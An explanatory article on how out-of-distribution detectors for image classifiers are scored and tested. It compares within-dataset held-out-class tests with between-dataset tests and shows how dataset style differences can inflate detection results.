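# Within-dataset and between-dataset tests of out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

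## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that lie outside what a trained model learned to handle. An image classifier gives every picture a class from a fixed list, even when the picture shows something not on the list. An OOD detector is an added check that flags such pictures so that a person or a more cautious procedure can take over.

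Cottier (2020), in *Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection*, trained one classifier on the bird, cat, dog, frog and ship classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two easy sources of pictures that this classifier should reject are the other five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, deer, horse and truck) and a different collection, such as the close-up photographs in Street View House Numbers (SVHN).

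No picture in either test belongs to a known class, so the right answer is always "unknown". Detectors usually score much lower on the held-out classes (a within-dataset test) than on the house numbers (a between-dataset test). Some of the higher score may reflect real sensitivity to unfamiliar objects, and some may reflect cruder differences between two collections of photographs. Which score is the better guide to how a classifier will behave in use depends on how much each contributes.

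### From a picture to a class name

A neural classifier works in stages. Most of its layers turn the pixels of an image x into a list of numbers, the features f(x). The last layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each known class k and adds a constant, which yields one number per class, the logit:

z_k(x) = w_k · f(x) + b_k

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

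p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

These probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so when the five-class classifier is given a horse, it has to divide the full 100% among bird, cat, dog, frog and ship.

The exponential in the softmax turns a modest lead in one logit into a high probability, so an unfamiliar image is unlikely to get an even 20% for each of the five classes. If one logit leads the other four by 4, its class gets a probability of 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The top probability is therefore a poor measure of confidence, but it can still be useful for ranking images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, which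 is far too high, but a random CIFAR-10 image still had a higher top probability than a random scene 95% of the time.

### Two ways for a picture to differ

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset as a joint distribution P(X,Y) over images X and labels Y. Semantic shift is a change in P(Y), as when new classes appear, which also changes P(X). Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the relationship between inputs and labels stays constant.

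For the five-class classifier, a pencil sketch of a dog is a covariate shift, and an image of a house number is both a covariate shift and a semantic shift. A CIFAR-10 horse is a semantic shift with little covariate shift, because the photograph comes from the same collection as the training images.

Yang and colleagues point out that most work on OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift, where an input belongs to none of the classes in the training data. If a classifier has learned the class "dog" from photographs, it should label a sketch of a dog correctly, not reject it. They allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may reject any image unlike the training data.

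Cottier offers a definition that does not separate the two shifts. It compares how probable an image is in a wide world of pictures, p_w, with how probable it is in the training distribution, p_i:

s(x) = log p_w(x) − log p_i(x)

An image counts as OOD when s exceeds a chosen threshold. On this reading, the unfamiliar look of a house number is as legitimate a reason to reject it as its unfamiliar content, whereas on the semantic reading the look lets a detector reject the image without recognizing that its content is new. Much of the disagreement over the two tests comes from the choice between these readings. Nobody can compute p_w or p_i for photographs, so detectors use substitutes.

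### The image collections

Eight datasets recur in the experiments:

- **CIFAR-10:** 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- **CIFAR-100:** the same number and size of images in 100 classes, none of them a CIFAR-10 class.
- **Tiny ImageNet:** 200 classes from ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.
- **SVHN:** close-ups of house numbers, in ten classes, one per digit.
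- **LSUN:** scenes such as classrooms and bridges, with 10,000 test images in ten categories.
- **Places:** also scenes; the common version, Places365, has 365 categories.
- **ImageNet-1k:** larger photographs of objects in 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart.
- **ImageNet-21k:** the fuller ImageNet, with nearly 22,000 classes (some papers write ImageNet-22K), which supplies OOD classes for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k.

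### Five detection scores

A detector gives each image a detection score S(x), which is higher for more familiar images, and accepts the image as known if S(x) reaches a threshold. The scores below are all post-hoc, meaning they are computed from a trained classifier without retraining it, so its accuracy on the known classes does not change.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the classifier's top probability:

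S(x) = max_k p_k(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as still hard for later methods to beat.

**Maximum logit** skips the softmax:

S(x) = max_k z_k(x)

The case for using the maximum logit instead of MSP is clearest when known classes resemble one another. Suppose a picture could be either of two similar dog breeds and the logits are 10, 10 and 0. MSP is then about 50%, which suggests the picture may be unfamiliar, even though the only doubt is over the breed. The maximum logit is still 10. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that switching from MSP to the maximum logit hardly mattered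 on CIFAR-10, where the share of correctly ordered known–OOD pairs went from 90.08% to 90.22%. With a Places365 classifier, it rose from 76% to about 86%, averaged over five OOD sets. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, still called maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, though they improved on it by adding some of the next-largest logits.

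**Energy** pools all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy as E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k(x)), leaving out an optional temperature, and use its negative as the score:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

Log MSP equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Both quantities tend to be larger for known images, so the subtraction cancels part of the difference between known and OOD images. For example, logits of (10, 4, 4) and (6, 0, 0) both give an MSP of 99.5%, but their negative energies are about 10 and 6. Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real images: their CIFAR-10 classifier gave one CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and one SVHN image 0.99, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

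They also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the images. This argument is weaker than the example, because adding 5 to every logit of an image changes the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax, and so the usual training loss, unchanged. The loss therefore does not determine the energy, and the main reason to use the score is how well it works. *TriScore* (2026) identifies another weakness: some classes get larger logits on average than others on ordinary known images, regardless of the evidence in a given image. It proposes subtracting these class-wise averages before computing the energy.

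**Mahalanobis distance** ignores the logits and looks at where an image falls among the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each known class c and a single covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and then take

S(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

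This score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class mean. The distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where known images vary more.

The justification is that Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features of each class failed a standard test of normality. The name also refers to several versions of the method. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and SVHN as OOD, Lee and colleagues ranked 93.9% of pairs correctly using the final features alone, and 99.1% when they combined features from several layers and perturbed the input.

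**Nearest-neighbour distance** drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues scale each feature vector to length 1, g(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and measure how far the test image lies from its k-th closest training image, x_(k):

S(x) = −‖g(x) − g(x_(k))‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents ODIN, a detector that makes two changes to MSP. ODIN divides all logits by a large temperature (up to 1,000) before the softmax, so that the score behaves more like one built on logits. It also shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to raise the scores of known images more than those of OOD ones.

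The threshold for any of these scores can come from known images alone, typically as the value that accepts 95% of them. But Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and pixel shift on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, then tested on the rest of that dataset. Cottier objects that such a test doesn't measure how well ODIN detects kinds of OOD image that the tuning never covered, although later evaluations without such tuning also found that ODIN performed well.

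### From scores to a grade

Take five known images with scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD images with scores 0.95, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of known–OOD pairs in which the known image scores higher. The five known images and four OOD images form 20 pairs. The known images at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all four OOD images, those at 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than three each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The total is 16 of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80, or 80%. Random scores give 50%. AUROC needs no threshold, and it is the same whether the goal is to find the known images or the OOD images.

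**FPR95**, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, uses a single threshold instead. A threshold of 0.80 accepts four of the five known images (80%) and one of the four OOD images, the one at 0.95, so the false positive rate is 25%. Accepting at least 95% of five images means accepting all five, which lowers the threshold to 0.60. The OOD image at 0.70 is then accepted too, so FPR95 is 50%. Random scores give 95%, and lower is better.

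Papers define FPR95 in two opposite ways. Liang and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) measure the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known images. Cottier and *MorphSNN* (2026) measure the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. For the nine scores above, the second definition gives 60%, because catching the OOD image scored 0.95 means rejecting three of the five known images. FPR95 values that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

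AUROC and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently on the same images, because FPR95 describes one operating point and AUROC averages over all of them. Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP using a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on SVHN. Energy had a clearly better FPR95, accepting 35.6% of OOD images against 48.5% for MSP, but its AUROC was slightly worse, at 91.0% against 91.9%.

A detector's score also depends on the OOD dataset used to test it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 9% of SVHN images and 84% of Places365 images as in-distribution, using the same classifier. Its average over the five OOD sets was 38%, which is far from both results.

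**Average precision** summarises the precision-recall curve, with OOD images as the positives. The nine images are ranked from least to most familiar, and precision is calculated at each OOD image as the share of images up to that point, including that one, that are OOD. The four values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and their mean is 0.83. A detector with random scores would get roughly the share of OOD images in the test, here 4/9 or 0.44.

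If we replace each known image with ten that have the same score, the detector still tells the two groups apart just as well, and AUROC and FPR95 stay at 80% and 50%. But the four shares become 1/1, 2/2, 3/13 and 4/34, so average precision falls to 0.59.

Some researchers want the measure because of that sensitivity. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported it beside AUROC because AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. In the enlarged example, finding three of the four OOD images also means flagging ten known images, which an AUROC of 80% does not show. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning systems, uses AUROC as its main threshold-free measure and the precision-recall area as a secondary diagnostic.

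Between tests with different shares of OOD images, the comparison breaks down. Cottier trained ten classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 classes, and gave all ten both tests. OOD images made up 50% of the within-dataset test and 16.67% of each between-dataset test. The averages for MSP were:

| Test | AUROC | Average precision | Chance level of average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 82.9% | 80.7% | 50% |
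| SVHN | 91.6% | 62.4% | 16.67% |

The held-out classes are a harder test than SVHN by AUROC but appear easier by average precision, which Cottier warns is not directly comparable between the two tasks. Correcting average precision for chance afterwards does not resolve the disagreement, because the ranking depends on the correction used. Subtracting the chance level leaves 31 points for the held-out classes and 46 for SVHN, so the held-out classes again appear harder. Dividing those gains by the largest possible gain over chance gives 61% and 55%, which makes the held-out classes appear easier. A fair comparison by average precision needs the same share of OOD images in both tests from the start.

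## How the two kinds of test are built

A between-dataset test works with any classifier already trained on the full dataset, because the OOD images come from a different dataset. A within-dataset test holds out some classes as OOD, so it requires training a new classifier without them.

### Images from another dataset

The between-dataset recipe has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the classes of one dataset, or download one.
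2. Choose one or more other datasets to supply the OOD images.
3. Remove any class or image that belongs to a known class.
4. Convert the remaining images to the size the classifier accepts.
5. Score them together with the test images of the known classes, and compute AUROC or another measure.

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for between-dataset tests in 2016. They tested their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on random noise and on SUN, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene. They tested their classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, on handwritten characters, printed letters, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs and noise. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier work on anomaly detection with deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary datasets, and reusing existing datasets made evaluation easier.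 Hendrycks and Gimpel also held out classes, but only for text. They trained one classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects and tested it on the other five.

Liang and colleagues enlarged the collection for ODIN. They made two OOD sets each from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, one by cutting a random 32-by-32 patch from each image and the other by shrinking the whole image to that size. A patch may show only a piece of wall or fur, while a shrunken image keeps the overall layout, so the two sets from each source are rather different tests. Liang and colleagues also added 8,925 shrunken scenes from iSUN, a subset of SUN, and two kinds of noise.

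Step 3 is easy to neglect. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) pointed out that Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared code base and set of benchmarks, therefore removed 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images from its test for CIFAR-10 classifiers and 2,502 from its test for CIFAR-100 classifiers. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) instead dropped 18 whole classes that ImageNet-1k shares with Places-434, a 434-category version of Places.

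The resizing method in step 4 matters because it can leave traces that a detector picks up. Cottier resized OOD images by the same method as the known ones, as far as he could determine what that was, because a deployed system has to prepare every image before detecting which ones are OOD and so can't treat the two groups differently.

For years, authors chose their own datasets for step 2. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) charted the test sets of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark specifies which datasets to use. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, Places365 and Textures, a collection of surface patterns. They leave out the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet used in ODIN because these have visible resizing artefacts.

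The benchmark also reserves 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for tuning detectors, from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. This is stricter than ODIN's practice of tuning on part of each test dataset, but the separation is incomplete because Tiny ImageNet is also in the near-OOD group.

### Classes held out of one dataset

For a within-dataset test, the researcher picks the classes to hold out, deletes their images from the training set, trains a classifier with one output for each remaining class, and then scores test images from both groups. Each new choice of held-out classes costs another training run. The main versions differ in how many classes they hold out and how often they repeat the exercise:

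| Version | Known / held-out classes | OOD share of all test images | Classifiers to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one class out, CIFAR-10 | 9 / 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Random halves, CIFAR-10 | 5 / 5 | 50% | 10 |
| Half of ImageNet-1k | 500 / 500 | 50% | 1 per split |
| Open-set split, CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 40% | 5 |
| Open-set split, Tiny ImageNet | 20 / 180 | 90% | 5 |
| One class against the rest, CIFAR-10 | 1 / 9 | 90% | 10 |

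The 6/4 and 20/180 splits come from open-set recognition. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze, Han and colleagues trace the field to a 2013 paper by Scheirer and colleagues, three years before Hendrycks and Gimpel. Bendale and Boult brought the problem to deep networks in 2016. In 2018, Neal and colleagues established the standard tests, which use 6/4 splits of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and a 20/180 split of Tiny ImageNet. Researchers report the average over five random splits. On these small datasets, Vaze and colleagues needed 2 to 6 hours per split on one graphics card, or 10 to 30 hours for all five.

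In their account, open-set recognition deals only with new classes and includes classifying the known images correctly, whereas OOD detection covers every kind of shift and lets methods train on extra OOD examples. The distinction is less clear in practice. Yang and colleagues expect an OOD detector to preserve classification accuracy too, and see the test protocol as the only remaining difference between the fields. Zhang and colleagues complain that the two names have led researchers to develop methods in parallel and compare them on separate benchmarks.

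Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out one class at a time. For CIFAR-10 they trained ten classifiers, each missing a different class, training each one three times, for a total of 30 trainings per training method. They did the same with STL-10, another ten-class dataset. To test finer distinctions, they built five small datasets from ImageNet: 12 classes of hounds, 10 of cars, 9 of snakes, 6 of spiders and 6 of fungi. Holding out each of these 43 classes in turn, with three runs each, makes 129 trainings. They considered beetles but dropped them because the labels "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" sometimes overlapped.

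Ahmed and Courville advise against relying on a single fixed split, because most of the variation in results comes from which class is held out. In their experiments with MSP, average precision was 14% when automobiles were held out and 49% when deer were, against a chance level of 10%. Repeated runs with the same held-out class varied much less, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

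Cottier raises two objections to leaving out one class at a time. First, it requires a separate classifier for each class left out, so ImageNet-1k would need 1,000 of them. Roady and colleagues skipped a detection method made of such classifiers for this reason. Second, the unfamiliar images a system encounters in use will not all belong to one class, so averaging over ten single-class tests does not show how well a detector performs on several new classes at once.

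His alternative was to hold out a random half of the classes and repeat this ten times. There are 252 ways to choose five classes out of ten, but only ten ways to leave one out, and the method needs only ten classifiers even for CIFAR-100. He concedes that training ten classifiers per dataset is a burden and that a random half has no natural meaning. Each classifier also learns only half the usual classes, which makes its task easier than normal. Yang and colleagues similarly note that open-set splits in general test a classifier that is no longer standard.

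Roady and colleagues split the classes in half on a larger scale, training on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes or 217 of the 434 Places classes. They tested each classifier on three kinds of OOD images: random noise, images from the other dataset, and images from the held-out classes. Each test used 10,000 known and 10,000 OOD images, which kept the share of OOD images constant, as a fair comparison by average precision would require.

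The opposite extreme is to train on one class and treat all the others as OOD. This leaves nothing to classify, and MSP can't rank the images because a softmax over a single class gives every image a probability of 100%. Ahmed and Courville discourage the design for another reason. They argue that real applications with one normal class usually involve detecting subtle variations of the same object, while the OOD images in this test show plainly different objects.

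### Choosing held-out classes by resemblance

The oldest measure of how hard an open-set test should be is openness, which depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes. If a classifier is trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, openness is the same whichever four are left out, even though an unknown truck is much closer to a known automobile than an unknown frog is. Vaze and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k and found that going from 1,000 random unknown classes to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the effect of replacing 1,000 dissimilar classes with 1,000 similar ones.

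Those similar and dissimilar classes are part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its largest test uses the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as known and takes the unknown ones from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k with about 11,000 classes. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". The distance d(u, c) between an unknown class u and a known class c is the length of the path between them in the tree, and the total for u is

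D(u) = Σ_c d(u, c), summed over all 1,000 known classes.

Sorting the unknown classes by D(u) gives a Hard set of 1,000 classes close to the known ones and an Easy set of 1,000 distant ones.

Summing an unknown class's distances to all known classes can obscure its similarity to one of them. With three known classes, for example, an unknown class at distances 2, 10 and 10 has a total of 22, and one at distances 7, 7 and 7 has a total of 21. The second counts as harder because its total is lower, although only the first is close to a known class that a classifier is likely to confuse it with. With 1,000 known classes, a single very similar class hardly affects the total.

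The benchmark's three smaller tests avoid this by looking for the closest known class or a specific kind of kinship. Each stays within one type of object:

- **Birds (CUB):** 100 known and 100 held-out species. The dataset records 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and each species i gets a vector m_i of how often each attribute appears in its photographs. The similarity of two species is (m_i · m_j) / (‖m_i‖ ‖m_j‖), and the difficulty of a held-out species is its similarity to the most similar known one.
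- **Cars (Stanford Cars):** 98 known and 98 held-out classes. A Hard class shares its make and model with a known car and differs in body type or year. An Easy class shares only the make.
- **Aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft):** 50 known and 50 held-out variants. A Hard variant belongs to the same family as a known one, as the A330-200 and A330-300 do. A Medium one shares only the manufacturer, and an Easy one not even that.

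For the bird split, Vaze and colleagues drew a million possible sets of known species and kept the one that gave the most difficult test. They are least satisfied with the car split, because cars with similar names may not look alike. Classifiers for such datasets normally start from a network trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet contains some of the same classes, so Vaze and colleagues started from a network trained without labels on Places instead.

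The argument for these narrow datasets is that they make it clearer what counts as a new class. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats that is then shown a poodle. The poodle is new if the classes are breeds but not if they are dogs and cats, and the training images alone can't settle which is meant. A classifier trained on 100 bird species has far better evidence that its classes are species. The argument applies most strongly to the small open-set splits, where many different rules could separate the four or six classes.

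Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, measure difficulty by the detector's own behaviour and not by any tree or list of attributes. They also test ImageNet-1k classifiers on ImageNet-21k classes, after removing several kinds of doubtful class:

- classes above or below a known one in the tree ("bear" when "brown bear" is known);
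- objects that usually appear together with a known one ("pool table" and "pool ball");
- duplicates under another number ("hen" occurs twice);
- classes with fewer than 200 images.

Genuine lookalikes stay in. The viceroy butterfly, for instance, mimics the monarch, which is a known class.

From each remaining class they take 200 images, 150 to estimate its difficulty and 50 for the test itself. The severity of class u is the average detection score of the 150:

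severity(u) = (1/150) Σ_x S(x)

A high value means that the detector rates these unknown images as similar to known ones. The classes are then sorted by severity, and a 1,000-class window moves along the list one class at a time. With 20,000 classes, this would give 19,001 overlapping groups. The groups at every tenth percentile, from the 0th to the 100th, become severity levels 0 to 10.

Galil and colleagues produced separate severity levels for each combination of classifier and detection score, covering 525 classifiers. They wanted to avoid the bias of ImageNet-O, an earlier set of difficult images selected because they fooled one network, ResNet-50, which consequently does worse on it than all the other classifiers they tested. Because the levels are specific to each classifier, two classifiers at level 5 are tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues say the scores are still comparable,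 but they compare each classifier at its own median difficulty. The Semantic Shift Benchmark uses the same images for every classifier, so its difficulty levels may not match what is hard for a given classifier, whereas severity levels do by definition.

### Tests between the two kinds

Several common tests combine features of both kinds of test. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are separate datasets, but the images in both come from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Using one as OOD data for the other needs no retraining, as in any between-dataset test, yet the photographs look much alike. Cottier counts this as a between-dataset test because the two datasets were selected and labelled separately.

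Testing ImageNet-1k against ImageNet-21k is even closer to a within-dataset test. ImageNet-1k is part of ImageNet-21k, so the remaining classes are in effect already held out, and anyone with a standard ImageNet-1k classifier can run the test without training a new one. This makes 1,000-class tests practical, provided the classifier did not see the remaining classes earlier in training. Cottier ran a similar, smaller test of Tiny ImageNet classifiers on the 800 ImageNet-1k classes that Tiny ImageNet leaves out, with the images shrunk in the same way.

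In CIFAR+N, another standard open-set test, the classifier trains on only four CIFAR-10 classes, for example airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the OOD images come from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. Like a within-dataset test, it requires retraining the classifier, but it takes its unknown images from a second dataset. Vaze and colleagues doubt that a classifier that rejects a bee or a porcupine in this test has necessarily responded to the new object, since lower-level differences in the images might be enough to cause the rejection.

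Near-OOD and far-OOD are a separate distinction, about resemblance and not about where the images come from. All four combinations exist:

| | Close to a known class | Plainly different |
|---|---|---|
| **Within-dataset** | One A330 variant held out, another known | Frogs held out, only vehicles known |
| **Between-dataset** | CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier | House numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier |

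The terms have also changed meaning between versions of the OpenOOD benchmark. In the first version, Yang and colleagues separated the two by type of shift. Near-OOD sets had only a semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also had an obvious covariate shift. Under that rule, the held-out frogs would be near-OOD no matter how little they resemble a truck. In a later version, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets for CIFAR-10 by content, counting pictures of objects as near-OOD and pictures of digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD.

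For ImageNet-1k, OpenOOD v1.5 found no clear line between near-OOD and far-OOD datasets because the 1,000 classes are so varied, so it grouped the datasets by their difficulty in experiments. The near-OOD group consists of the Semantic Shift Benchmark's Hard set and NINCO, a hand-checked collection of 5,879 images. The far-OOD group consists of Textures, a selection of plant photographs from iNaturalist, and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web images. The first OpenOOD did not list iNaturalist or OpenImage-O as far-OOD. Because datasets were placed in the near-OOD group for their low scores, lower scores on near-OOD than on far-OOD images are not a finding about ImageNet classifiers.

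## How differences between datasets give the answer away

The people who assemble a dataset choose where to find images, how to frame the object, how much to compress the files and how to shrink them. These choices leave traces in every image. If the known and OOD images come from different datasets, a detector can use those traces to separate them without recognising any object.

### Naming the dataset an image came from

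In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested how well a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 recognition datasets. The best version identified the source of new images 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

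Some of this comes from content, because one dataset may contain more city streets and another more countryside. To reduce that effect, Torralba and Efros cropped only the cars from five datasets and repeated the experiment. The classifier still identified the right dataset for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

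Object recognisers learn these habits even when they aren't trained to name the dataset. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and found an average precision of 53.4% on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 27.5% on images from the other five.

Networks can still tell image collections apart, even when the collections are larger and more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to identify which of three huge web collections, YFCC, CC or DataComp, an image came from, using a million training images from each. A modern network was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Even a network with 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual size, reached 72.4%.

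As a control, Liu and He drew all their "datasets" at random from a single collection. The network could then only memorize which image belonged to which group, and the task became intractable as they added images. A within-dataset test also uses a single collection but divides it by class, so differences in how people photograph each class remain. In their own ImageNet subsets, Ahmed and Courville noticed that people usually photograph ringneck snakes in somebody's hand and race cars on a race track, so a detector could reject a held-out ringneck snake because of the hand.

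Both versions of the game are limited as evidence about OOD detection because the classifiers trained on labelled examples from every dataset, whereas an OOD detector normally learns only from the known images. The game shows that the marks exist and that a network can find them, but not that a given detector will be affected by them.

### A toy model with two cues

A small invented example shows how much a strong dataset difference can hide. Suppose a detector extracts two independent numbers from each image, an object cue a and a style cue b. For OOD images, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For known images the spread is the same, but the means are d1 and d2. The best way to combine the cues is to weight each by how well it separates the groups:

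S = d1 · a + d2 · b

The average score of the known images is then d1² + d2² higher than that of the OOD images, and the standard deviation within each group is √(d1² + d2²). The groups therefore lie √(d1² + d2²) standard deviations apart. AUROC compares one random image from each group, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as a single score, so

AUROC = Φ(√(d1² + d2²) / √2)

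where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

A detector with an object cue of d1 = 1 and a style cue of d2 = 3 has an AUROC of 0.987. A detector with the same style cue but no object cue (d1 = 0) still gets 0.983, so the two would look about equally good on a between-dataset test.

A within-dataset split largely removes the style cue. Without that cue, the detector with an object cue gets an AUROC of 0.76, and the one without gets 0.50, which is chance. The 0.76 figure assumes that the first detector now relies on the object cue alone. If it still gives style three times the weight of the object cue, style only adds noise and AUROC drops to 0.59.

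A real detector doesn't necessarily use both cues. Training a classifier to tell its known classes apart does little to preserve information that doesn't help with that task. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, prove a version of this for linear classifiers under simplifying assumptions. They show that after training, the weights are zero in every direction that does not separate the centres of the known classes. An OOD image can therefore differ from the known ones by any amount in those directions without changing the logits.

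They checked this on artificial four-dimensional data with four classes that differed in only two of the dimensions. Moving the OOD points along the other two dimensions left AUROC at about 50% for MSP, energy and a gradient-based score. Moving them along a dimension that separated the classes raised AUROC to between 73% and 80%.

Deep networks follow the rule less strictly. For them, Long and colleagues offer a proof under stronger assumptions and an experiment with DomainNet, which has pictures of the same objects in six styles. They trained classifiers on 300 kinds of object in five of the styles, then tested them on the same kinds of object in the sixth. Here only the style was new:

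| New style | Objects classified correctly | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw (line doodles) | 14.5% | 80.4% | 88.0% |
| Infograph (information graphics) | 21.9% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Clipart | 61.7% | 53.0% | 73.7% |

MSP detected a new style mainly when the style also made the classifier much less accurate. Most objects were still recognisable in clip art, and MSP barely detected that style. Nearest-neighbour distance, which is computed from the features rather than the class probabilities, detected all three styles. It detected new styles better than new objects in familiar styles, for which its AUROC was only 65% to 67%. How much style differences improve results in a between-dataset test therefore depends on the detection score as well as the datasets.

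### A detector built on raw pixels

Ahmed and Courville tested how far a detector can get with almost no information about objects. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, treating each colour channel separately, and used the likelihood of an image as its detection score. No neural network was involved. They then ran this detector on the OOD sets that Liang and colleagues had made for ODIN, and on held-out CIFAR-10 classes:

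| OOD images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 99.03% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 99.77% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 99.21% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes, average of ten tests | 11.17% |

Chance is about 10% for the held-out classes. The other OOD sets are about as large as the CIFAR-10 test set, so chance is near 50% for them if all the images are used. The contrast is still very large after allowing for this difference. The pixel model achieved almost all of the possible improvement over chance on four of the five between-dataset tests. On the held-out classes, it improved on chance by about one point out of a possible 90, while MSP from a trained classifier reached about 35%.

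The result on cropped LSUN is poor even though pieces of rooms and buildings are plainly unlike CIFAR-10 photographs. Ahmed and Courville found that most of these patches have a uniform colour and texture. A Gaussian model gives a high likelihood to images whose pixels lie close to the mean, and a flat patch can lie closer to it than an ordinary photograph does, because the narrow distribution of flat patches sits inside the wider distribution of photographs.

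A short calculation shows the effect. Take a model of 100 independent pixel values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the known images. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of an image x is

−½ Σ_i x_i²

Known images score −50 on average, while OOD images with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 average −12.5. The known images' scores vary by only about 7 around their average, so practically every OOD image scores as more familiar than the known ones.

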